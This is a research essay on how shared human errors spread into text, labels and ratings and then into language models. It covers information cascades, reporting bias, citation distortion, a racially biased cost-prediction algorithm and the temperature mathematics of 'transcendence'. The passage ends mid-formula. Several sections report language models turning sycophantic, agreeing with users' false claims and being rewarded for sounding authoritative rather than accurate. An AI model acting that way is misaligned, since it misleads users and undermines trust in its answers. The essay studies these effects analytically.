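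The choice of average complicates the Zürich results. Students who were shown an average saw the arithmetic mean, which a few enormous guesses had inflated. For the population density of Switzerland, the mean of all first guesses was 2,644 people per square kilometre, while the median was 130 and the truth was 184. Typical guesses were too low and the displayed mean was usually too high, so students who moved towards it often moved in the right direction. The collective error did fall slightly, as Lorenz and colleagues acknowledge, but this is weak evidence of collective wisdom.

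### The same mistake without any contact

The students made their first guesses with money at stake and before seeing anyone else's, yet they shared a tendency to guess too low. The median first guess was below the truth on all six questions, although by less than 1% on one of them. On three questions (the length of the border and the annual numbers of rapes and assaults in Switzerland), at least half of the students guessed less than half the true value. Lorenz and colleagues note that many students had trouble choosing the right order of magnitude. That alone would produce random errors, but most of these errors were underestimates.

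Many people can have the same false memory. This is called a Mandela effect, after the common false memory that Nelson Mandela died in prison in the 1980s. In *The Visual Mandela Effect as Evidence for Shared and Specific False Memories*, Prasad and Bainbridge (2022) showed 100 adults three versions of each of 40 familiar logos and characters and asked which was the real one. On seven of the 40, people mostly picked the same wrong version. For example, they picked a Monopoly mascot with a monocle, though the mascot has never worn one. In The Conversation's *New study seeks to explain the Mandela Effect*, the researchers say that people chose the correct version of these seven images about a third of the time or less, which is no better than guessing, but were very confident.

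Clearer Thinking's *Report #8* describes a replication with 389 people that found the same effect for all seven images and for an eighth, Tom from *Tom and Jerry*. The replicators also found a mistake in the original statistics. After they corrected it, the original data no longer showed a significant effect for one image, Waldo from the *Where's Waldo?* books, but the new data did.

Prasad and Bainbridge tested whether people misremember the seven icons because they have seen wrong versions of them. They collected 100 images of each icon from Google. According to the Association for Psychological Science's *Visual Memory Distortions Paint a Picture of the Past That Never Was*, the false feature appeared in 28% of the pictures of Waldo and 18% of the Volkswagen logos. The *Star Wars* robot C-3PO, who has one silver leg, had two gold ones in 24% of his pictures, and his legs were out of sight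 in another 51%. The false feature appeared in none of the pictures of the Monopoly man, Curious George or the Fruit of the Loom logo, yet when 50 people drew the icons from memory, half of those drawing the Monopoly man added a monocle. Prasad and Bainbridge suggest that people associate monocles with rich 19th-century capitalists and so add the one they expect to see.

People had discussed several of these examples on internet forums for years, so some participants may have picked up the idea from others. For the same reason, seven out of 40 is not an estimate of how often people misremember pictures in general. But these discussions can't easily explain how a false memory became common enough for people to start discussing it.

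Misinformation from a shared source can also give people the same false memory. In July 2026, *Shared memories of event details in the human brain* reported an experiment in which participants saw events and later received misleading details about them. By the final test, 6.8% of their memories contained a misleading detail that was absent from their first recall. Pairs of participants often had the same false memory, including pairs who had watched different versions of the scene.

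### When shared expectations meet a shared record

Outside the laboratory, the two routes usually work together. Salahshour, Bhargava and colleagues (2026) combined them in an experiment reported in *Private Noise and Public Error in Collective Information Acquisition*. They put 600 people into groups of four and asked them to estimate the temperature of a room over 25 rounds. An on-screen thermometer always showed the true value, but they warned participants that it might not be reliable. The scale had no units and the true values ran from 50 to 250, so the readings often clashed with everyday ideas about how warm a room is. Participants made their first estimates alone, and most were too low.

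From the second round on, participants also saw the other members' previous estimates. Some groups saw these estimates unaltered. In others, the experimenters added random errors of up to five units. The errors either differed for each participant, as if each had misread the number, or were entered in the shared record, so that everyone saw the same wrong number, as with a misprint in a textbook.

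Groups with errors in the shared record spent more rounds clustered tightly around a wrong value than groups whose members misread it separately (p = 0.016). People in both kinds of group gave their peers' estimates about the same weight, but the errors in those estimates were correlated when they came from the record. In a group of four, each person sees three estimates, and any two people have two of those three in common. The paper's equations imply that the errors in what two people see have a correlation of two-thirds if the errors are in the record, and zero if each person misreads separately. Groups with separate misreadings sometimes corrected themselves better than groups with an accurate record, apparently because a little scatter weakened a mistaken consensus.

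Salahshour and colleagues ran the same task with AI agents based on GPT models. The agents reported less confidence when the numbers were noisy, but errors in the shared record harmed them much less than they harmed people.

Errors can also grow as they pass from person to person. The Association for Psychological Science describes experiments by Sun, Han and Firestone in which 700 people reproduced unfamiliar shapes from memory and tended to make them spikier than the originals. When people copied earlier participants' copies, the shapes quickly became more jagged and grew new appendages. The errors added up because people tended to exaggerate in the same direction, whereas random errors would have partly cancelled out along the chain.

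### When discussion or diversity repairs the error

Discussion helps when some members of a group have information that the rest lack, but it can do harm when most of them have the same wrong idea. *Studying the “Wisdom of Crowds” at Scale* (Simoiu, Sumanth and colleagues, 2019) describes a study by Koriat in which discussion improved answers to questions that individuals got right more often than chance, and worsened answers to questions that they got right less often than chance. Condorcet's jury theorem predicts the same pattern for voting. *Improving Collective Estimations Using Resistance to Social Influence* describes an equivalent effect for numerical estimates. People move towards the most common estimates, so a crowd that began with a bias ends up clustered more tightly around the wrong value.

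A crowd's accuracy also depends on what its members see of each other's answers. Simoiu and colleagues collected more than 500,000 answers to 1,000 questions. When people saw no one else's answers, the crowd's answer to a typical question was more accurate than about 65% of individual answers. Seeing the three latest answers, or three from the most confident people, made little difference. But the crowd did worse when people saw its current consensus before answering, as they do on many rating websites.

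Other experiments have found that influence helps. Becker and Brackbill, in *Network dynamics of social influence in the wisdom of crowds*, report that it reliably improved group estimates in decentralised networks, where everyone has equal influence. Centralised networks made the estimates worse, according to Northwestern University's summary of their work, *How does network structure influence the wisdom of crowds?* If everyone moved the same fraction of the way towards the group average, the average would not change. It can improve only if people further from the truth move more than the others, perhaps because they are less sure of themselves. In a centralised network, everyone moves towards the few people at the centre, who may be wrong.

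*The distribution of initial estimates moderates the effect of social influence* argues that studies disagree partly because the first guesses are spread out differently. In Zürich, the first guesses were large and lopsided. A group judging the number of sweets in a jar might start with a quite different pattern, and the same feedback could then push it the wrong way. Simoiu and colleagues cite an experiment in which this happened. Seeing the previous guess or the average guess led people to overestimate the number of sweets, while seeing the best guess so far led them towards the truth, though someone had to know the answer to identify the best guess.

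Diversity is a good remedy for shared error if people are wrong for different reasons, but a wide spread of answers is not enough. The Zürich students disagreed enormously about most questions, and the typical guess was still too low. A few surveyors would have improved the estimate of the border's length more than another thousand students would have. Similarly, X-ray measurements improved the estimate of the electron's charge.

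### How correlated the resulting texts are

Suppose everyone in a group writes down their answer, and a language model later learns from those answers. If the group was in a cascade, the errors of everyone who joined it have a correlation of 1. In the example where each signal is right two times in three, a thousand answers from people who joined the cascade are only as informative as one source that is right 80% of the time.

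Groups that have no contact can fall into different cascades. If 1,100 people are split into eleven isolated groups of 100, and each group has an 80% chance of settling on the right answer, there is about a 99% chance that most of the groups will be right. If the same people formed a single group, it would have only an 80% chance of being right. Adding texts from people who haven't read one another therefore helps with errors that spread by influence. Older texts may also be worth more than their number suggests, because some of them date from before the group converged.

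When people conceal their doubts, their published statements may agree almost perfectly while their private letters and answers to anonymous surveys do not. A collection of mostly public writing will therefore overstate the agreement.

Errors are usually less correlated when people have no contact, but the correlation is harder to remove. For example, a test might have 40 questions like the ones about logos. Each person has a two-thirds chance of being wrong on seven of them and a 15% chance on each of the other 33. People answer separately, so nobody's mistake affects anyone else's. The error correlation across all 40 questions is still about 0.2, because people tend to fail on the same seven. By the formula for averages, any number of such people together are no more reliable than about five independent ones. On the seven hard questions a large majority will almost certainly be wrong, and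 eleven isolated groups will be wrong together, unless some of them lack whatever causes the mistake.

Many shared errors probably arise independently in different people and then spread by copying. Some of the people who drew C-3PO with two gold legs presumably misremembered him on their own, and their pictures are now among those that everyone else sees.

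## How shared errors reach text, labels and ratings

A machine learns what people believe only indirectly, from their writing, records of their decisions and the ratings they give. Errors can enter through each of these even when the people themselves are not mistaken. For example, people rarely write that humans have spleens, even though nearly everyone knows it.

### What writers leave out

Gordon and Van Durme (2013), in *Reporting Bias and Knowledge Acquisition*, use the term reporting bias for the difference between how common things are and how often people write about them. They looked at Knext, a program that extracts general statements about the world from sources such as books, blogs and Wikipedia. Knext had extracted 934,721 statements that people can have eyes, but only 1,568 that they can have spleens.

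They also counted phrases in about a trillion words of web text from around 2006. "Murdered" appeared almost four times as often as "breathed", and "was late" 15 times as often as "was on time". For crashes, they could compare the text with US figures for 2006:

| Vehicle | Crashes | Miles travelled per crash | Mentions of crashes in web text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Car | 4,341,688 | 387,562 | 1,748,832 |
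| Motorcycle | 101,474 | 122,209 | 269,158 |
| Aeroplane | 83 | 79,746,988 | 603,933 |

Per mile, motorcycles crashed about 650 times as often as aeroplanes, yet people wrote about plane crashes more than twice as often. Each plane crash got about 2,700 times as many mentions as each motorcycle crash. (This is only a rough figure, since the web text also covers other years and countries.)

Gordon and Van Durme give two main reasons. People tend to leave out what their readers already know, as the philosopher Paul Grice observed, so they mention that a man has one leg but not that he has two. They also prefer to write about things that interest them. Even if everything they write is true, a learner makes an error when it treats how often something is mentioned as how often it occurs. Cyc, a long-running project to give computers common sense, once inferred that everyone born before 1900 was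 famous, because its data included only famous people from that period.

More text of the same kind doesn't correct this, because nearly all writers leave out the same things. People who judged the quality of 480 of Knext's statements preferred those it had found at least twice to those it had found once, but further repetition made no difference.

A learner can recover some of the missing knowledge from hints. Someone who writes "both my legs hurt" implies that people normally have two legs, and "I dropped the glass, but it didn't break" implies that dropped glasses often do. Language models train on such sentences, which probably helps explain how they learn so much that nobody states directly. But the hints don't restore the true proportions, because even passing references mention planes that crashed far more often than planes that landed.

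### How citation strengthens a weak claim

Scientists also leave things out, and their omissions can favour one side of a question. Greenberg (2009), in *How citation distortions create unfounded authority*, traced one claim about inclusion body myositis, a muscle disease, through the medical literature. The claim was that patients' muscle fibres produce β amyloid, a protein better known for its role in Alzheimer's disease, and that the protein damages the fibres. Greenberg searched the PubMed database for every English-language paper that addressed the claim up to October 2007 and found 242, linked by 675 citations relevant to it.

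Very few of these papers contained relevant data from patients. Four papers, all from one laboratory, reported data that supported the claim, and six reported data that weakened or refuted it. Three of the six came from independent laboratories and covered 35 patients. The researchers found no affected muscle fibres in 28 patients and five or fewer in each of the other seven, although a typical sample contains thousands of fibres. Two more came from the same laboratory as the supportive papers. One of these two was never cited again by the laboratory's members, who cited other data on the protein 104 times.

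The four supportive papers received 94% of the 214 citations to these ten papers, or about 50 each, while the six critical papers received about two each. Unlike many negative results on candidate genes for depression, the critical results were published, but later authors rarely cited them.

Most of the claim's apparent support came from papers with no data on the question. Greenberg measured this by counting citation paths, or chains of citations that lead from one paper to another. If 50 papers cite a review and the review cites four experiments, those 54 citations create 200 paths to the experiments. Between 1996 and 2007, supportive citations grew sevenfold, to 636, while supportive paths grew 777-fold, to 220,553. Four review papers by one research group lay on 95% of all paths. The critical view had 21 citations and 28 paths.

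The claim also became firmer as authors repeated it. One early paper suggested that deposits of the protein "may represent early changes" in the disease. A later paper cited it and stated as fact that the deposits come before other damage. Of the 37 citations for this point, nine were to papers that didn't discuss it. In another case, researchers had found none of the protein in three of five patients and only a few affected fibres in the other two. Three later papers cited that result as confirmation of the claim.

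A language model trained on this literature would learn from at least 200 papers that present the claim as likely or established, and from six with data against it. Greenberg suggests the literature may be an information cascade, since no review mentioned the contrary data and many of the authors may never have heard of it. If so, most of the 200 papers add no evidence for the claim.

Greenberg did not test whether the claim was true, and he points this out. He also chose the claim from his own specialty, and a colleague checked only 17% of the statements and citations he extracted. Evidence from other fields suggests that citation bias is common but often weaker than in Greenberg's network. *Selective citation in scientific literature* reports that studies finding harm from the plastics chemical bisphenol A were 1.5 times as likely to be cited as studies finding none. In Greenberg's network,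 the difference was more than twentyfold.

*Pulmonary Metastasectomy for Colorectal Cancer* describes a case closer to Greenberg's. It examines 51 follow-up studies of an operation to remove bowel cancer that has spread to the lungs. These studies cited one another heavily, but an article that questioned whether the operation works received only two citations.

Careless citation also contributes to shared errors. *MyCites*, a proposal for marking inaccurate citations, mentions a check of 306 citations in ecology, in which 7.2% pointed to an article that did not support the statement at all. These errors may start out random, but they become shared if later authors copy the statement without opening the article.

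### Claims that outlive their retraction

A journal can retract a paper when it learns that the paper is badly wrong, but this often has little effect on what other people have already written. Hu, who works on research integrity at the publisher Taylor & Francis, gives an example in *When Errors Become Consensus* (2026). In 2008 a journal retracted a trial of omega-3 supplements for chronic lung disease after an investigation confirmed that its data had been falsified. Eleven years later, according to research that Hu cites, more than 100 papers, reviews, textbooks and other publications still cited the trial favourably, and almost none of them mentioned the retraction.

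A retraction notice applies only to the original article, so a developer who removed every retracted paper from a training set would still leave in the publications that relied on them. Hu adds that thousands of further articles cite those publications. A warning placed in the false text would reach a model trained on that text, although the model may not learn from it as intended.

### "Vegetative electron microscopy"

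Some errors spread even though nobody believed them. Freethink's *AI thinks “vegetative electron microscopy” is real* describes how that meaningless phrase got into several recent scientific papers. It probably began when someone digitised two-column journal articles from the 1950s. The software seems to have read across the page, joining "vegetative" in one column to "electron microscopy" in the other.

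The mistake then probably entered Common Crawl, a free collection of text from billions of web pages. OpenAI used Common Crawl to train GPT-3, released in 2020. In 2022 a Russian chemist noticed the phrase in an environmental science paper, which the journal has since retracted. Alexander Magazinov, a software engineer who investigates scientific fraud, found the 1950s articles. He suggested that language models had learned the phrase and reproduced it when researchers used them for help with writing.

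A team at Queensland University of Technology tested part of this explanation by giving various models passages from the old articles and checking whether they continued with the nonsense phrase. Models older than GPT-3 did not, but GPT-3 did, and the phrase also appeared in the output of Claude 3.5, a later model from Anthropic. This is good evidence that the phrase was in the training data. Showing that a particular author got it from a model is harder, because authors can also copy from one another. Freethink doesn't report how many papers contain the phrase.

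The phrase is so odd that almost any appearance of it suggests copying, which helped the investigators. It also helped that OpenAI had named Common Crawl as a source for GPT-3, since developers often keep such details secret. A false sentence that sounded plausible could spread in the same way, but nobody would have a reason to look for it.

### Medical costs in place of medical need

Machines also learn from records of what people did. The label is often something an organisation already had on file, which may differ from what the developers wanted to know.

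In *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm*, Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues (2019) studied a commercial algorithm that US health systems used to choose patients for extra help, such as dedicated nurses and more appointments. By industry estimates, health systems applied tools of this kind to roughly 200 million people a year. The algorithm used a year of each patient's insurance data, including diagnoses, medications and costs but not race, to predict the patient's total medical costs for the following year. It was meant to find the patients with the greatest needs, and cost seemed a reasonable label because sicker people usually cost more to treat.

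The researchers examined the scores of 6,079 Black and 43,539 White patients at a large academic hospital. Patients who scored in the top 3% automatically qualified for the programme. At that cutoff, Black patients had an average of 4.8 chronic illnesses and White patients had 3.8, so Black patients tended to be sicker than White patients with the same score.

The algorithm predicted costs about equally well for Black and White patients. But Black patients cost $1,801 less per year than White patients with the same number of chronic illnesses. Obermeyer and colleagues suggest several reasons, including difficulty getting to appointments, less trust in the health system, and differences in how doctors treat Black patients. Many separate decisions had lowered spending on Black patients, and the algorithm learned that pattern. Language models have also repeated false written claims about race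 and medicine, but in this case cost would be a misleading label for health needs even if every bill were accurate.

To see how much this mattered, the researchers simulated a fairer selection. They replaced healthier White patients just above the cutoff with sicker Black patients just below it until the two groups were equally ill at the cutoff. This raised the share of automatically selected patients who were Black from 17.7% to 46.5%. However, the simulation used patients' actual illnesses, which a real algorithm would have to predict.

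In a more realistic test, the researchers trained new algorithms on the hospital's data, changing only the label. The three labels were total costs, avoidable costs (those from emergency visits and hospital stays) and the number of active chronic conditions. The table describes the top 3% of patients under each label.

| Label | Black patients in the top group | Top group's share of all costs | Top group's share of all active chronic conditions |
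|---|---|---|---|
| Total costs | 14.1% | 16.5% | 10.5% |
| Avoidable costs | 21.0% | 14.2% | 13.0% |
| Active chronic conditions | 26.7% | 12.1% | 14.8% |

Changing the label from total costs to chronic conditions nearly doubled the share of Black patients. The change made the algorithm worse at finding expensive patients but better at finding sick ones, which was the programme's purpose.

Doctors also reviewed patients below the automatic cutoff, so they could have corrected the scores, but they made little difference. Black patients made up 19.2% of those who enrolled. The figure would have been 18.3% if the hospital had picked at random among patients with similar scores, and 26.9% if it had picked those with the most predicted chronic conditions.

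### Why more records of the same kind do not help

Suppose that each label equals the true value plus an offset b, which is the same for everyone in a group, plus a random error with variance σ². If a learner averages n such labels, and the random errors are independent, its expected squared error is

b² + σ²/n.

The second term shrinks as n grows, but the first doesn't change. For example, suppose the annual costs of similar patients vary with a standard deviation of $10,000. The average of 100 patients' costs then has a typical random error of $1,000. With 10,000 patients it is $100, and with a million it is $10. The $1,801 gap between Black and White patients stays the same, so a larger dataset only helps the algorithm reproduce the gap more reliably.

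Leaving out race doesn't solve the problem either. The algorithm used patients' past costs, which presumably reflected the same gap in spending.

The real case fits this reasoning. The manufacturer repeated the analysis on its national dataset of 3,695,943 patients, about 75 times as many as the hospital had supplied, and found the same bias. Black patients had, in total, 48,772 more active chronic conditions than White patients with the same scores. The manufacturer and the researchers then kept the data and the training method but replaced the label with an index that combined predicted health and predicted cost. The excess fell by 84%, to 7,758.

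The new label may also have shared errors. A patient's record lists only the conditions a doctor has diagnosed, so people who see doctors less often can look healthier than they are. Obermeyer and colleagues expect similar problems elsewhere. Algorithms that predict crime, for example, learn from recorded crime, which partly depends on where the police look.

### Raters who trust a confident tone

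Ratings are labels that people produce specifically to train or test a model. Averaging them removes individual quirks but keeps any preference that most raters share, and a model trained on the ratings learns to satisfy that preference.

Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2023), in *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard*, tested whether a confident tone makes raters overlook errors. They had language models write summaries, product descriptions and how-to guides, with hidden instructions to sound cautious in some cases and authoritative in others. Crowdworkers then looked for factual errors, with instructions to check facts on Wikipedia or Google. The researchers checked a sample themselves.

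| Tone that the instructions asked for | Crowdworkers found factual errors in | Researchers found factual errors in |
|---|---|---|
| Cautious and uncertain | 7.1% of answers | 12.5% of answers |
| No particular tone | 4.3% | 20.3% |
| Authoritative and persuasive | 2.2% | 24.6% |

The crowdworkers found the fewest errors in the authoritative answers, where the researchers found the most. The researchers checked only 300 answers, about 60 for each of five sets of instructions. The difference between their error rates of 20.3% and 24.6% therefore amounts to only two or three answers, so the authoritative answers may not really have been less accurate. The gap between the crowdworkers' 2.2% and the researchers' 24.6% is much too large to explain this way. However, the researchers knew what they were testing, and they acknowledge that their judgements may not be strictly unbiased.

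Inattention doesn't seem to be the main cause. In an earlier part of the study, the researchers sometimes showed raters an answer that a model had written for a different request, and the raters marked it down more than 97% of the time. But they also rated these answers as less factual, although the facts in them had not changed. Hosking and colleagues suspect that raters form an overall impression first and that this affects their other judgements.

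Separate raters gave the overall quality scores and could use any criteria they liked. Factual errors lowered these scores much less than refusals to answer did. The scores correlated strongly with assertiveness (0.68), although this doesn't prove that one caused the other. A model trained on such scores could therefore improve its rating by sounding more certain, without becoming more accurate.

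### Raters who prefer agreement

Sycophancy is the tendency of a model to tell users what they want to hear. *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2023) found it in five AI assistants. For example, when a user tentatively suggested a wrong answer to a factual question, accuracy fell by up to 27% in the worst-affected model.

"Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models" examined whether human ratings contribute to sycophancy, using 15,000 pairs of answers from Anthropic's public dataset. In each pair, a rater had marked one answer as better. GPT-4 labelled how the answers differed on 23 features, such as truthfulness and whether they matched the user's views, and the study then estimated how much each feature affected the rater's choice. Matching the user's views was consistently among the best predictors of which answer raters preferred.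 But no single feature changed the probability that an answer was preferred by more than about six percentage points, and raters also favoured truthful answers.

Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues at Meta (2026), in *From Preference Data to Personalization*, found that the preference for agreement is weak and depends on who is rating. They used an AI grader to score how far each answer validated what the user had said. In Anthropic's dataset, the preferred answer was more agreeable in 35.5% of pairs and less agreeable in 24.9%, with the rest tied. Excluding ties, raters chose the more agreeable answer about 59% of the time. The figure was also 59% in Chatbot Arena, where members of the public vote on answers, but only 52% in Community Alignment, which collected ratings in five countries to study differences in values.

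Agreeing with a true statement is not an error, and much of the preference for agreement appeared when the user was right. When users made unjustified claims about morality or relationships, the datasets differed sharply. In Chatbot Arena, raters chose the more agreeable answer 23.4 percentage points more often than the less agreeable one. The difference was 3.4 points in Anthropic's dataset and −2.3 in Community Alignment, where raters slightly preferred answers that pushed back. A developer could therefore reduce this error by choosing different raters or instructions, but adding more votes from Chatbot Arena would reinforce it.

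If users in the dataset are usually right, raters will often have good reason to prefer responses that agree with the user, but Bhattacharjee and colleagues warn that a model may learn a general link between agreement and reward.

### How training can magnify a weak preference

A reward model, which learns to predict raters' choices, typically assigns a score r to each answer and predicts that answer A will beat answer B with probability

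1/(1 + exp(−(r_A − r_B))).

Suppose two answers differ only in that one agrees with the user, and raters choose that one 56% of the time. The reward model will then score it about 0.24 higher, because ln(0.56/0.44) ≈ 0.24. In the standard version of the next stage, the ideal model gives each answer its original probability multiplied by exp(r/β) and rescaled, where r is the answer's score and β controls how far the model may move from its starting point.

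If the two answers were equally likely at first and β is 1, the trained model agrees with the user 56% of the time, the same rate at which raters preferred agreement. If β is 0.1, it agrees about 92% of the time. Lowering β amplifies the raters' preferences, much as lowering the sampling temperature amplifies differences in frequency in text.

*How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (2026) analyses this process mathematically. RLHF, or reinforcement learning from human feedback, is the usual name for training on human ratings. *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (2026) summarises the main condition. To a first approximation, sycophancy grows if the model's pre-RLHF answers that endorse the user's view receive higher scores on average than its other pre-RLHF answers.

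Real answers differ in many ways at once, so the outcome is less predictable than in the example. Sharma and colleagues optimised answers increasingly strongly against the reward model that Anthropic used for Claude 2. Some forms of sycophancy increased and others decreased, perhaps because the reward model also rewarded other qualities.

Shared preferences can also enter ratings made by a machine. Bhattacharjee and colleagues had an AI judge turn values such as empathy and supportiveness into rules for grading answers, then trained a small model, Llama 3.2 3B, on the grades. The model agreed inappropriately about three percentage points more often when the rules emphasised these values than when they played them down. The team had chosen values likely to have this effect, and when it chose values at random, the effect went in both directions.

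A preference for a pleasant style may also reduce accuracy. In *Training language models to be warm and empathetic makes them less reliable*, Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher (2025) fine-tuned five models on 3,667 pairs of messages and replies, after rewriting the replies to sound warmer while keeping the same content. The models' error rate on questions about facts, medicine and conspiracy theories rose by an average of 7.4 percentage points. When users stated a false belief, the warm models' error rate was 11 points higher than that of the originals. Two of the models, given the same training with cold replies, did about as well as the originals or better.

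This experiment suggests that raters who like warm answers could make a model less accurate without ever preferring a false answer to a true one. It used no ratings, so it doesn't show that raters cause the problem.

### Model-written text in the training data

Much of what people now publish is partly written by language models, and later models may train on it. François Chollet, an AI researcher, told Freethink that he expects this to cause more and more problems. Hu uses the term "synthetic consensus" for claims that seem credible mainly because people and machines keep repeating them. The phrase "vegetative electron microscopy" suggests that an error can travel from old text to a model and back into new papers, but one example isn't enough to estimate how often this happens.

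Hu quotes a finding by Shumailov and colleagues that indiscriminate training on model-written text makes "tails of the original content distribution disappear", meaning that later models lose the rarer kinds of content. This could make shared errors worse, because a correction is often much rarer than the error. But the finding is about rare content in general, not how many false claims spread or how much more common they become.

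Suppose again that 90% of passages put the ratio of bacteria to human cells at ten to one, and 10% give the correct ratio. A model trained on these passages and sampled at a temperature of 0.5 gives the correct ratio about 1.2% of the time. A second model, trained only on the first one's answers and sampled at the same temperature, gives it about once in 6,600 answers, because sampling at this temperature squares the odds against it each time.

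Keeping human-written text in the training data limits the damage. If half of the passages in each round still came from people, 10% of whom gave the correct ratio, the share of passages with the correct ratio would fall to about 5% and stay there. At a temperature of 1, that share would remain at 10% on average, though a rare answer could still drop out of a small sample by chance.

This calculation assumes that models add no information. In practice, later stages of training reduce common misconceptions, so a current model's answers about bacteria may be more accurate than most older web pages. Model-written text could therefore improve the training data on errors that experts have already corrected, but it is less likely to help with errors that developers and raters share.

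## What training does with random and with shared errors

A language model can sometimes be more accurate than the people whose text it learned from, even though pretraining teaches it to reproduce its sources in proportion, errors included. Researchers have found several ways this can happen, mostly by training small models on data whose errors they had planted or could measure. These mechanisms remove random errors well. When errors are shared, most of the mechanisms are much weaker, and the simplest one does harm.

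### Why imitation alone does not beat the best source

Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2024), in *Transcendence*, start with an idealised learner. A number of experts, k, answer questions, and each training example comes from one of them at random. Given question x, expert i gives answer y with probability fᵢ(y|x). A learner with unlimited data that minimises the usual training loss ends up with the average of the experts:

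f̄(y|x) = (f₁(y|x) + … + fₖ(y|x))/k.

Suppose each answer gets a score, such as 1 if it is right and 0 if it is wrong. The learner's expected score is the average of the experts' expected scores, so it can't exceed the best expert's. If three experts are right 50%, 60% and 70% of the time, the learner is right 60% of the time.

Lowering the sampling temperature can lift a model above this ceiling by moving its output towards a majority vote among its sources. Zhang and colleagues prove that if the vote beats the best expert, the model does too whenever the temperature is low enough.

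The vote works even with a single expert. If that expert usually gives the right answer but sometimes picks one at random, the model does better than the expert. The vote also works when experts know different fields and guess outside them, because their guesses are spread thinly over all the possible answers, while the person who knows the field puts all their probability on the right one. Both results depend on the mistakes being random.

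### Chess players who blunder in different ways

Zhang and colleagues tested the idea on chess. Using about a billion games from Lichess, a chess website, they trained models with 50 million parameters (the numbers that training adjusts) to predict the next character in the record of a game. The training data did not include the board, the rules or the players' ratings. They trained each model only on games by players rated below 1000, 1300 or 1500. Each model then played 300 games against three levels of the chess program Stockfish, and lost any game in which it failed to produce a legal move in five attempts.

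At a temperature of 0.001, the models trained on games by players rated up to 1000 and up to 1300 both played at a rating of about 1500. They surpassed their players only at low temperatures, as the theory predicts. The model trained on games by players rated up to 1500 did not surpass its players at any temperature.

Most of the improvement came from a small share of positions. In games by the model with the 1000 limit, lowering the temperature from 1 to 0.001 raised its estimated chance of winning by an average of 2.15 percentage points per position, and by more than five in some. The model also chose Stockfish's preferred move 29.6% of the time, up from 22.6%. This fits the way weak players lose, which is by playing reasonably until they blunder. If different players blunder in different ways, a vote removes most of the blunders.

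To explain why the strongest group's model failed to improve on its players, Zhang and colleagues suggest that a player rated 1000 is like a player rated 1500 who makes random mistakes, but a player rated 1500 is not like a player rated 2000 who makes random mistakes. Players rated 1500 may instead share errors because they tend to overlook the same things.

The evidence for this is indirect. Stronger players' moves varied less, but that would also happen if stronger players agreed on the right move more often. The measurement also covers only positions that came up more than 100 times, which leaves out most of the middle of the game. A better test would be to count how often two players who both went wrong in the same position chose the same wrong move.

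### The same temperature with a shared mistake

Suppose 40% of writers answer each of two questions correctly. On the first question, the remaining 60% split evenly among three wrong answers. On the second, the remaining 60% all give the same wrong answer. A model that has learned these proportions and samples at a temperature of 1 answers each question correctly 40% of the time.

A temperature of 0.1 raises each probability to the tenth power before rescaling. When the errors differ, the right answer starts out twice as common as each wrong one and becomes 2¹⁰ = 1,024 times as likely as each of them. The model gives the right answer 1,024/1,027, or about 99.7%, of the time. When the error is shared, the wrong answer starts out 1.5 times as common as the right one and becomes about 58 times as likely, so the model gives the right answer only about 1.7% of the time.

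| Sampling temperature | Accuracy when 60% split among three wrong answers | Accuracy when 60% share one wrong answer |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40% | 40% |
| 0.5 | 57% | 31% |
| 0.25 | 84% | 16% |
| 0.1 | 99.7% | 1.7% |
| Approaching 0 | 100% | 0% |

(The proof in *Transcendence* uses a slightly different formula for temperature, but it has the same limit.)

Real questions usually attract both kinds of error, and the result then depends on whether any one wrong answer is more common than the right one. Suppose 40% of writers are right, 35% share a popular mistake, and the rest are spread over five rare mistakes. At a temperature of 0.1, the model is right about 79% of the time. If the popular mistake grows to 45% and the rare ones shrink to 15% in total, the model is right only about 24% of the time, even though 40% of writers are still right.

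Developers often get a similar effect by sampling many answers to the same question and taking the most common one, a method called self-consistency. *When Self-Consistency Backfires* (2026) finds that for small models, this lowers accuracy on most hard science problems. If a model's most likely answer is wrong, more samples make the vote more likely to be wrong. The study also tested two ways to predict, with little compute, which problems voting would help with. Neither agreement among a few samples nor the model's uncertainty about each piece of text worked.

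Newer models that reason at length before answering can be more prone to this. Althoubi (2026), in *Reasoning Concentrates Errors, and Self-Consistency Never Notices*, switched a reasoning mode on and off without changing the model's weights. In all ten comparisons, two wrong answers to the same problem were more likely to match with reasoning on. The overall harm to voting was smaller than this suggests, because reasoning also left fewer problems on which a vote could change the result. Many of these errors are probably the models' own rather than copies of human mistakes, but both kinds affect a vote in the same way.

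### Experts who write mostly about their own field

*Transcendence* assumes that every expert is equally likely to answer every question. Real people choose what to write about, which can help a model if they write mostly about what they know. *A Taxonomy of Transcendence* (Abreu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes three ways a model can outdo its sources. It can average away their separate mistakes (skill denoising), learn each subject mainly from those who know it (skill selection), or combine facts that no single source had all of (skill generalization).

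To test them, the researchers built a fictional world. They took the structure of a graph based on Wikidata, a public database of facts, and had a language model replace the real names with invented ones. The world had about 25,000 entities, such as people and countries, and 54,500 facts connecting them. The researchers then simulated experts, each with a version of these facts in which some correct entities were replaced by wrong ones of the same type. The experts produced short paragraphs from templates, and the researchers fine-tuned GPT-2, an early language model from OpenAI, on the paragraphs. Since the names were fictional, GPT-2 couldn't have learned the answers before fine-tuning.

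When each of 100 experts knew a random 20% of the facts, the model answered over 80% of questions correctly at a temperature of zero and close to 20% at a temperature of 1. About 80 experts were wrong about any given fact, but their wrong answers differed, so the 20 who were right usually formed the largest group.

For skill selection, Abreu and colleagues divided the facts into 5,000 fields and let each expert be accurate in some fields and ignorant in others. An expert included a fact in a paragraph with probability

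αs + (1 − α),

where s is the expert's accuracy in that field and α controls how far experts keep to what they know. If α is 1, an expert who knows nothing about a field never writes about it. If α is 0, experts write about every field equally. With enough experts and α close to 1, the model's accuracy was nearly perfect even when each expert knew only 1% of the facts.

This can work even when most people are wrong, because a model's answers depend on how many passages support each view, not how many people hold it. Imagine that 950 of 1,000 people share a misconception and the other 50 are specialists who know the right answer. If everyone writes one passage on the subject, 95% of the passages are wrong. If each specialist writes 40 and everyone else still writes one, there are 2,000 correct passages and 950 wrong ones. A model would then give the right answer 68% of the time at a temperature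 of 1 and 82% at 0.5. Correct passages outnumber wrong ones only if each specialist writes more than 19 times as many as each of the others.

Abreu and colleagues also derive a condition for beating both of two experts, a and b, without lowering the temperature. If r is an expert's expected score on a question and g is the share of the text on that question that the expert wrote, the average over all questions of

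(r_a − r_b)(g_a − g_b)

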